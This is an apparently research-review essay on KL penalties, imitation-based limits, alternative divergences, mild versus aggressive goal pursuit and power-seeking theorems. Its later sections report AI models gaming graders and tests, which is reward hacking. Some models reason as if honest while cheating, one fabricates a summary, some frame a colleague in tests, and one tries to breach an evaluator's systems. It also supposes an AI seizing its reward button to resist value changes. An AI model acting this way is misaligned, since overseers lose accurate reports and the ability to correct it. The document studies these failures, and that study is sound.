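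More training data for the imitator rules out only the twins whose trigger has already occurred, and new kinds of event keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers could therefore relax the KL budget only very slowly as the training data grew.

### A teacher who says nothing

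No one can run Solomonoff induction in full, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student and also served as the reference policy for an agent playing the teacher. A separate program rated the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and they capped the agent's total divergence over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats. Even 20 nats is less than 0.08 per token.

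With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of its KL divergence from the reference model came from the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

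GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the untrained model's conversations above those of the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time, and above those of the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty turns were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A per-token limit would have allowed more divergence in a longer conversation, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total KL divergence.

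A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a pattern that appears in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data fall silent even that often, though they did not measure it. If they are right, the agent was further from the teachers than from the model imitating them. The experiment also does not test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Cohen and colleagues ran three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had earned much less reward, so the results come from agents that had optimised successfully.

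### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

For example, suppose three explanations are plausible:

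| Action | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 25% |

If the true explanation is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a budget measured against the imitator also limits how far the agent departs from the person.

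The agent asks for help less often over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. It can still ask many times. If the probability fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions.

Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Using several models to represent the set of explanations may be a start, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues would rely on this only if there were a strong argument that the models covered all the relevant possibilities.

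In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Cohen and colleagues partly agree. They expect performance somewhat above human level, but say any such penalty could hold back a more capable system.

Another reader defended the plan, arguing that anyone who can extend the reward to new situations can probably extend a model of normal behaviour too. If so, a penalty based on imitation is not obviously more limited than reinforcement learning itself. The reply was that rewards extend further than behaviour does. We can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if we would never have taken the steps that led to it. This exchange is about what developers give up by staying close to human behaviour, and it does not affect the proof.

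One commenter compared the silent teacher to the slightly altered images that fool classifiers, and suggested checking whether text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary that reads "the teacher ignored the student" might look abnormal even when each empty turn looks likely given the one before it. The commenter had not tested the idea.

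### Reward models that are accurate on average

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a low error guarantees a policy with low regret, which is the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected test error does guarantee low regret. However, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

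A small example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 91% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and a harmful one once in a million. The reward model correctly scores the first two at 0 and 1, but scores the harmful answer at 20 when its true value is −5. Averaged over the reference policy's answers, the error is 0.000025 points. With a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time, because its odds against the ordinary answer are multiplied by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the average error had been below one millionth of a point, the harmful answer's score would have been wrong by less than one point, and this could not have happened.

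The result describes the worst case, and the outcome on a particular dataset may be much better. Developers can also collect new ratings of the policy's own responses, as Gao and colleagues suggested, which reveals errors once the policy starts to exploit them. But a low test error on the old responses does not show that the policy's new ones are safe.

The three failures have the same cause. The reward or the imitation is reliable on average over ordinary behaviour, but optimisation makes rare exceptions common, and the KL penalty grows too slowly as responses become rarer to prevent this.

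### Penalties that rise faster with rarity

One remedy is to replace the average logarithm of the density ratio with the average ratio itself. This gives the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

The penalty for raising a response's probability to 1% is now about 100 if it was one in a million and about 100,000 if it was one in a billion. For the heavy-tailed policy in the earlier table, the penalty grows with the threshold, from about 10,000 at $t=100$ to a million at $t=10{,}000$.

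A penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ also changes the optimum. A response's probability grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially, and responses with low enough rewards get probability zero. In the example with the harmful answer, $\beta=1$ makes that answer about 21 times as likely as before, which gives it a probability of about 21 in a million, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty.

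Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applied this penalty to direct preference optimisation by changing one line of the algorithm. Their guarantee requires the preference data to cover one good policy well, but not to cover every policy.

An independent test found little practical difference. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, re-implemented the method and trained models with a billion weights to summarise posts. A judge model rated its summaries above human ones 39.2% of the time, against 38.8% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. On a task that rewarded positive film reviews, it did slightly worse, scoring 92.8 against 95.0.

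Zhang and colleagues studied the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. As the order approaches infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which a quantiliser caps. They proved that for any order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This rules out unlimited proxy reward but does not show that the true value improves.

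The experiments made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With a KL penalty, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. When Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10 replaced KL, which is the order-1 case, that score generally rose and levelled off. But all the runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence never gets smaller as its order rises, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty.

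Some alternatives to KL are no safer. Total variation distance measures how much probability the new policy has moved from some actions to others. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely. A limit of 10 percentage points would let an agent take a harmful action 10% of the time even if the trusted policy never took it, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence would keep that action's probability at zero.

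### Penalties on visited states

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference policy in each decision and still reach very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated program that doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money, so it gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time. Over many doses, blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises differences from the reference policy in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there.

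Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the reference policy's behaviour. Measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the states and actions that the two policies visit. The idea is to split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a leftover part with variance $1-r^2$. A standard inequality says that changing the policy can shift the average of the leftover part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and the rest of the proxy gain must be real.

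With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1.5 at a divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. For the same proxy gain at a divergence of 9, the bound would be negative, so an improvement would not be guaranteed. Laidlaw and colleagues also showed that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

They tested the penalties in simulations where the reference policy's proxy and true rewards were correlated. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

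| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In glucose control, a KL penalty on visited states and actions reached −48.9, so most of the improvement there came from penalising states rather than from the choice of divergence. For each method, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but developers could not identify that strength in practice. Estimating the divergence between visited states also requires training an extra network.

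For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalising actions is the same as penalising visited states. In this setting, Laidlaw and colleagues found a true reward of 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Penalising visited states matters more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. A KL penalty on states would still fail when errors are heavy-tailed, so *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes the two lines of work as complementary.

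### Pessimistic reward models

Developers can also correct the reward scores, for example by taking the lowest score from several reward models. Xu and colleagues used a single reward model and trained it further. They trained it to keep predicting people's choices in the preference data, and to give low scores, relative to a reference policy's answers, to whichever of 64 sampled responses it currently ranked highest. A response kept a high score only if lowering it would make the model fit the preference data worse.

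They then ran PPO on the summarisation task with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward made the policy collapse, but training on the pessimistic reward did not. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward performed barely better than one trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty, though its divergence was more than ten times as large. A large divergence is therefore not harmful in itself, and a strict KL budget would have excluded this policy. On the film-review task, where the evaluation used the true reward, the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8.

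This method's theoretical guarantee covers only policies that pick the best of a fixed number of samples. Picking the best of 64 gives a KL divergence of about 3 nats, so only the experiment supports the good result at 114 nats.

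## Whether a model trained short of the optimum pursues goals mildly

How far training changes a model's weights and how hard the finished model pursues its goals can vary separately, so a model that developers deliberately stop training short of the optimum won't necessarily pursue its goals mildly.

### Two kinds of effort

A board-game program might use a neural network to estimate its chance of winning after each possible move, and always play the move with the highest estimate. If three moves have true winning chances of 50%, 60% and 55%, but the network estimates 52%, 54% and 57% halfway through training, the program plays the third move. After full training, the network's estimates are correct and the program plays the second. Stopping training halfway lowers the program's chance of winning by five percentage points, but it still plays to win, like the earlier chess program that looks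 only two moves ahead.

Suppose a network learns to copy an easygoing person booking flights, who takes the first reasonable fare 70% of the time and otherwise compares a few more. If training runs to convergence, the network does each with the same probability as the person. Its training loss is as low as it can go, but it isn't maximising savings or anything else when it books. Stopping training early could make it compare more fares than the person would, if it has learned to compare fares but not when the person stops.

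| | Pushes hard for an outcome | Does not push hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training halted early | Half-trained game program, which plays to win but misjudges moves | Half-trained imitator, which is relaxed but erratic |
| Training run to convergence | Fully trained game program, which plays to win and judges moves well | Fully trained imitator, which is as relaxed as the person |

The game program maximises because a person wrote that step into it. A language model has no hand-written maximising step, so whether it maximises anything depends on what it has learned, which incomplete training could affect.

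### Reward and habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the best-known argument that a model need not adopt its training objective as a goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

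Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward updates the robot's network, making it more likely to act the same way in similar situations. The network was processing rubbish and bins when the robot earned the reward, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but its training has never reinforced plans to press it.

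Some proofs guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, but Turner replies that they assume an agent that explores far more than any real agent does. A person who learned as the proofs assume would inevitably become a drug addict, because the high reward of drugs would spread back to every earlier decision that could lead to them.

Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward, arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the rewarded goal is also the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who care only about that.

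If Turner is right, a model may not pursue its training objective, but it could still pursue something else without restraint. For example, a robot that cares only about clean rooms might clean relentlessly. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the post, remarks in a footnote that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

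Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. He also noted that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining data includes a great deal of text about graders and rewards, so the model may already contain computations about them that further training could strengthen.

### Relying on imperfect optimisation

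One commenter agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, and said that an alignment strategy might try to exploit this, which people working on alignment at machine learning companies often discussed. But the commenter didn't see why training would fall short in the particular way Turner described. The commenter argued that no real reward signal matches the task perfectly, so a model that understands its situation well should earn more by aiming at reward than by aiming at the task. This would push gradient descent towards reward-seeking over time.

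A calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a model sometimes tries to complete the task, which earns an average reward of 0.90, and sometimes tries to satisfy whatever the grader checks, which earns 0.95. On the idealised reinforcement learning path described earlier, the odds that it targets the grader's checks rather than the task grow by a factor of $e^{0.05x}$, where $x$ is the number of rounds times the step size.

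| Starting share of grader-focused behaviour | Share at $x=20$ | Share at $x=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 148 in a million |

Stopping early helps a great deal in the first row and hardly matters in the second. Developers who relied on incomplete training would need to know both the starting share and the size of the advantage, and they can't easily measure either for a behaviour they haven't noticed.

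Turner replied to the reader by describing an agent that has always earned one point for each raspberry it reaches. It then meets a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, and training never includes the experience that would change it. Another reader objected that an agent that could foresee this change could also foresee the reward, and would go for the blueberry. Even if Turner is right, the agent is hardly mild, because it falls short of the optimum by protecting its existing goal.

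A later critic pointed out that a training method with no concept of reward-seeking can still produce a network that seeks reward. If only the left of two levers gives reward, a simple network learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if the levers are swapped after training. A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to adapt. After the swap, it might fail five times and then switch to the right lever, so it still pursues reward even though its weights no longer change.

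### Selection by developers

Developers also select for high performance when they choose algorithms, settings and checkpoints. The earlier exchange about stopping rules showed that this selection can add up over many decisions, and it may favour models that pursue goals aggressively.

Suppose two training runs produce models that differ mainly in persistence. One gives up on a coding task after a reasonable attempt and solves 50% of tasks, while the other keeps trying and solves 60%. A developer who compares them on 200 tasks and keeps the better scorer will choose the persistent model about 98% of the time, even if both runs stopped far from the optimum.

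The same process can favour restraint if developers measure it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on an OpenAI model that flattered its users, describes checking each candidate model for safety, behaviour and helpfulness. Those checks did not prevent the flattering version's release, so selection for good behaviour is only as reliable as the tests it uses.

### Power-seeking without optimality

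Some arguments that AI systems would seek power assume that they act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that assumption with a weaker one. Its first example is a situation in the video game *Pac-Man* where a ghost kills the player at once if he goes left, but he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death has the top score in two of them, so a player who maximises the score stays alive in the other four.

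The general result concerns any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. Let $A$ be a set of outcomes, such as death, and $B$ another set, such as the two fruits. The theorem requires $n$ ways of shuffling the setting, for instance by swapping the rewards of two outcomes, that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever a setting makes $A$ more likely than $B$, each shuffle reverses this.
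2. Each shuffled setting is one that the procedure allows.
3. Different shuffles never lead to the same setting, even when they start from different settings that favour $A$.

Then, among all the shuffled versions of any setting, those that favour $B$ outnumber those that favour $A$ by at least $n$ to 1, because each setting that favours $A$ yields $n$ distinct settings that favour $B$. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable. When $B$ contains the outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying alive or keeping its options open, they call the tendency towards $B$ power-seeking.

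The conditions do not require the agent to be optimal or its training to be complete. In one example, a learner tries five opening moves in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* for a fixed number of trials, then uses the one it estimates to be best. Settings that favour the other four moves still outnumber those that favour a given move by at least four to one. Turner and Tadepalli also expect, but have not proved, that if a training method approaches a procedure with such a tendency, the tendency will usually appear after a finite amount of training.

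Very weak training can remove the tendency. DQN, an early algorithm for learning to play video games, never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward could retarget it to the rooms beyond. The tendency depends on whether the agent can reach the larger set of outcomes, which it can do long before its policy is optimal.

Mildness alone doesn't remove the tendency either. In the *Pac-Man* example, suppose a player chooses based only on the scores and breaks ties at random. Averaged over the six assignments, each outcome is equally likely, so the player survives two-thirds of the time. This holds for a maximiser, a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes scoring at least 5, and even a player that ignores the scores and picks at random. A quantiliser can do better because its trusted source can favour some outcomes over others.

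That calculation also shows how little the theorem establishes about any particular agent. The theorem counts possible reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. Even an agent that picks blindly can have the tendency the theorem describes, so the tendency is not evidence that an agent is striving for power. Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build power-seeking AI, and they only speculate that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals. They also note that the results are not worrying for an AI whose aims match people's, and are less worrying for one that can be retargeted only over its immediate actions.

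### Flawed graders in 2025 and 2026

Language model training ends well short of an optimum, yet many recent models exploit mistakes in how people score them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that in tests by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task to get impossibly high scores. The models recognised that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. Asking for good behaviour did not always help. In METR figures given in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer had probably intended.

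Cheating has since made some evaluations hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at the highest rate of any public model tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

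More reinforcement learning seems to make specification gaming worse. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open-weight models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its designers did not intend. In one setting, a file that should have described a task was empty, and the grader checked only that each answer had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

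The trained model exploited such flaws more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because the training had included many coding problems. Part of the rise reflects skill, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Still, one could predict more exploitation from the direction of training, without assuming that training had reached an optimum.

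### What a KL penalty changed

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit the graders in its own training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with published models and varied the KL penalty. They trained four models on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. One weakness let a program stop early with a code that signals success. The instructions described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them.

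All four models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths tried, which were 0, 0.005 and 0.02. In a wider set of runs, lower penalties led to cheating sooner. The sizes of the rewards suggest why the penalty did not do more. Passing the tests earned 4 points. Turning a one-in-a-million exploit into a certainty costs about 13.8 nats, and at 0.02 points per nat that is only 0.28 points. (The comparison is rough, because the training algorithm rescales rewards.)

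The effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. The researchers mostly tested checkpoints saved just after cheating peaked. In the Olmo model with 7 billion weights, the average rate of misaligned answers was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with a penalty of 0.02. When given the chance to frame a colleague in one test, both versions did so 18% of the time. Other models, which had learned about the exploits from specially written documents and were trained without a penalty, did so up to 65% of the time.

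The penalty may also have made cheating harder to see. In pairs of runs that differed only in the penalty, the model with the stronger penalty more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Golechha and colleagues made this comparison in only two experiments and do not claim that the penalty was the cause. A causal link is plausible, though, because a short exploit adds little divergence, while rewriting a long passage of reasoning can add much more.

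Google handles a related risk by leaving one measure out of training. According to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company monitors the model's written reasoning but avoids training against the monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays informative. Google does use the monitors' findings to fix weaknesses in its training environments.

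### Habit or goal

Some of these behaviours look like the habits that Turner described. MIRI reports that one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores began to mention such creatures, and the habit grew as OpenAI trained new models on their answers. A model can pick up a habit like this without having a high score as its goal.

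Misleading reports can also come from habit. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that when a model misrepresents its work, its reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only a statement that it will now write a summary. Models that cheat more also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, which may reflect a general tendency to bluff.

Other evidence fits reward-seeking better. In one setting used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a multiple-choice question came with a note that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This is close to Turner's test, because the model must choose between the reward and the task. This setting had one of the highest rates of exploitation, although a model might have read the note as an instruction. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution,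 Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research argues that current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and are not pursuing hidden long-term plans. Schoen warns that a model with a long-term goal could behave in exactly the same way on a test.

Even copies of a single model can differ in what they will do to reach a goal. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. They solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, other agents learned of it through a shared library, and answers to the remaining problems arrived within 27 minutes. Nine agents deliberately exploited the flaw, and five more did so after holding back at first.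 Another 24 refused, and some of those reported the others. The remaining 62 never noticed. All the agents came from the same training, so the extent of that training cannot explain the differences between them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model in one analysis of its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear link to how capable the model was. One model went as far as writing a program and running it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.
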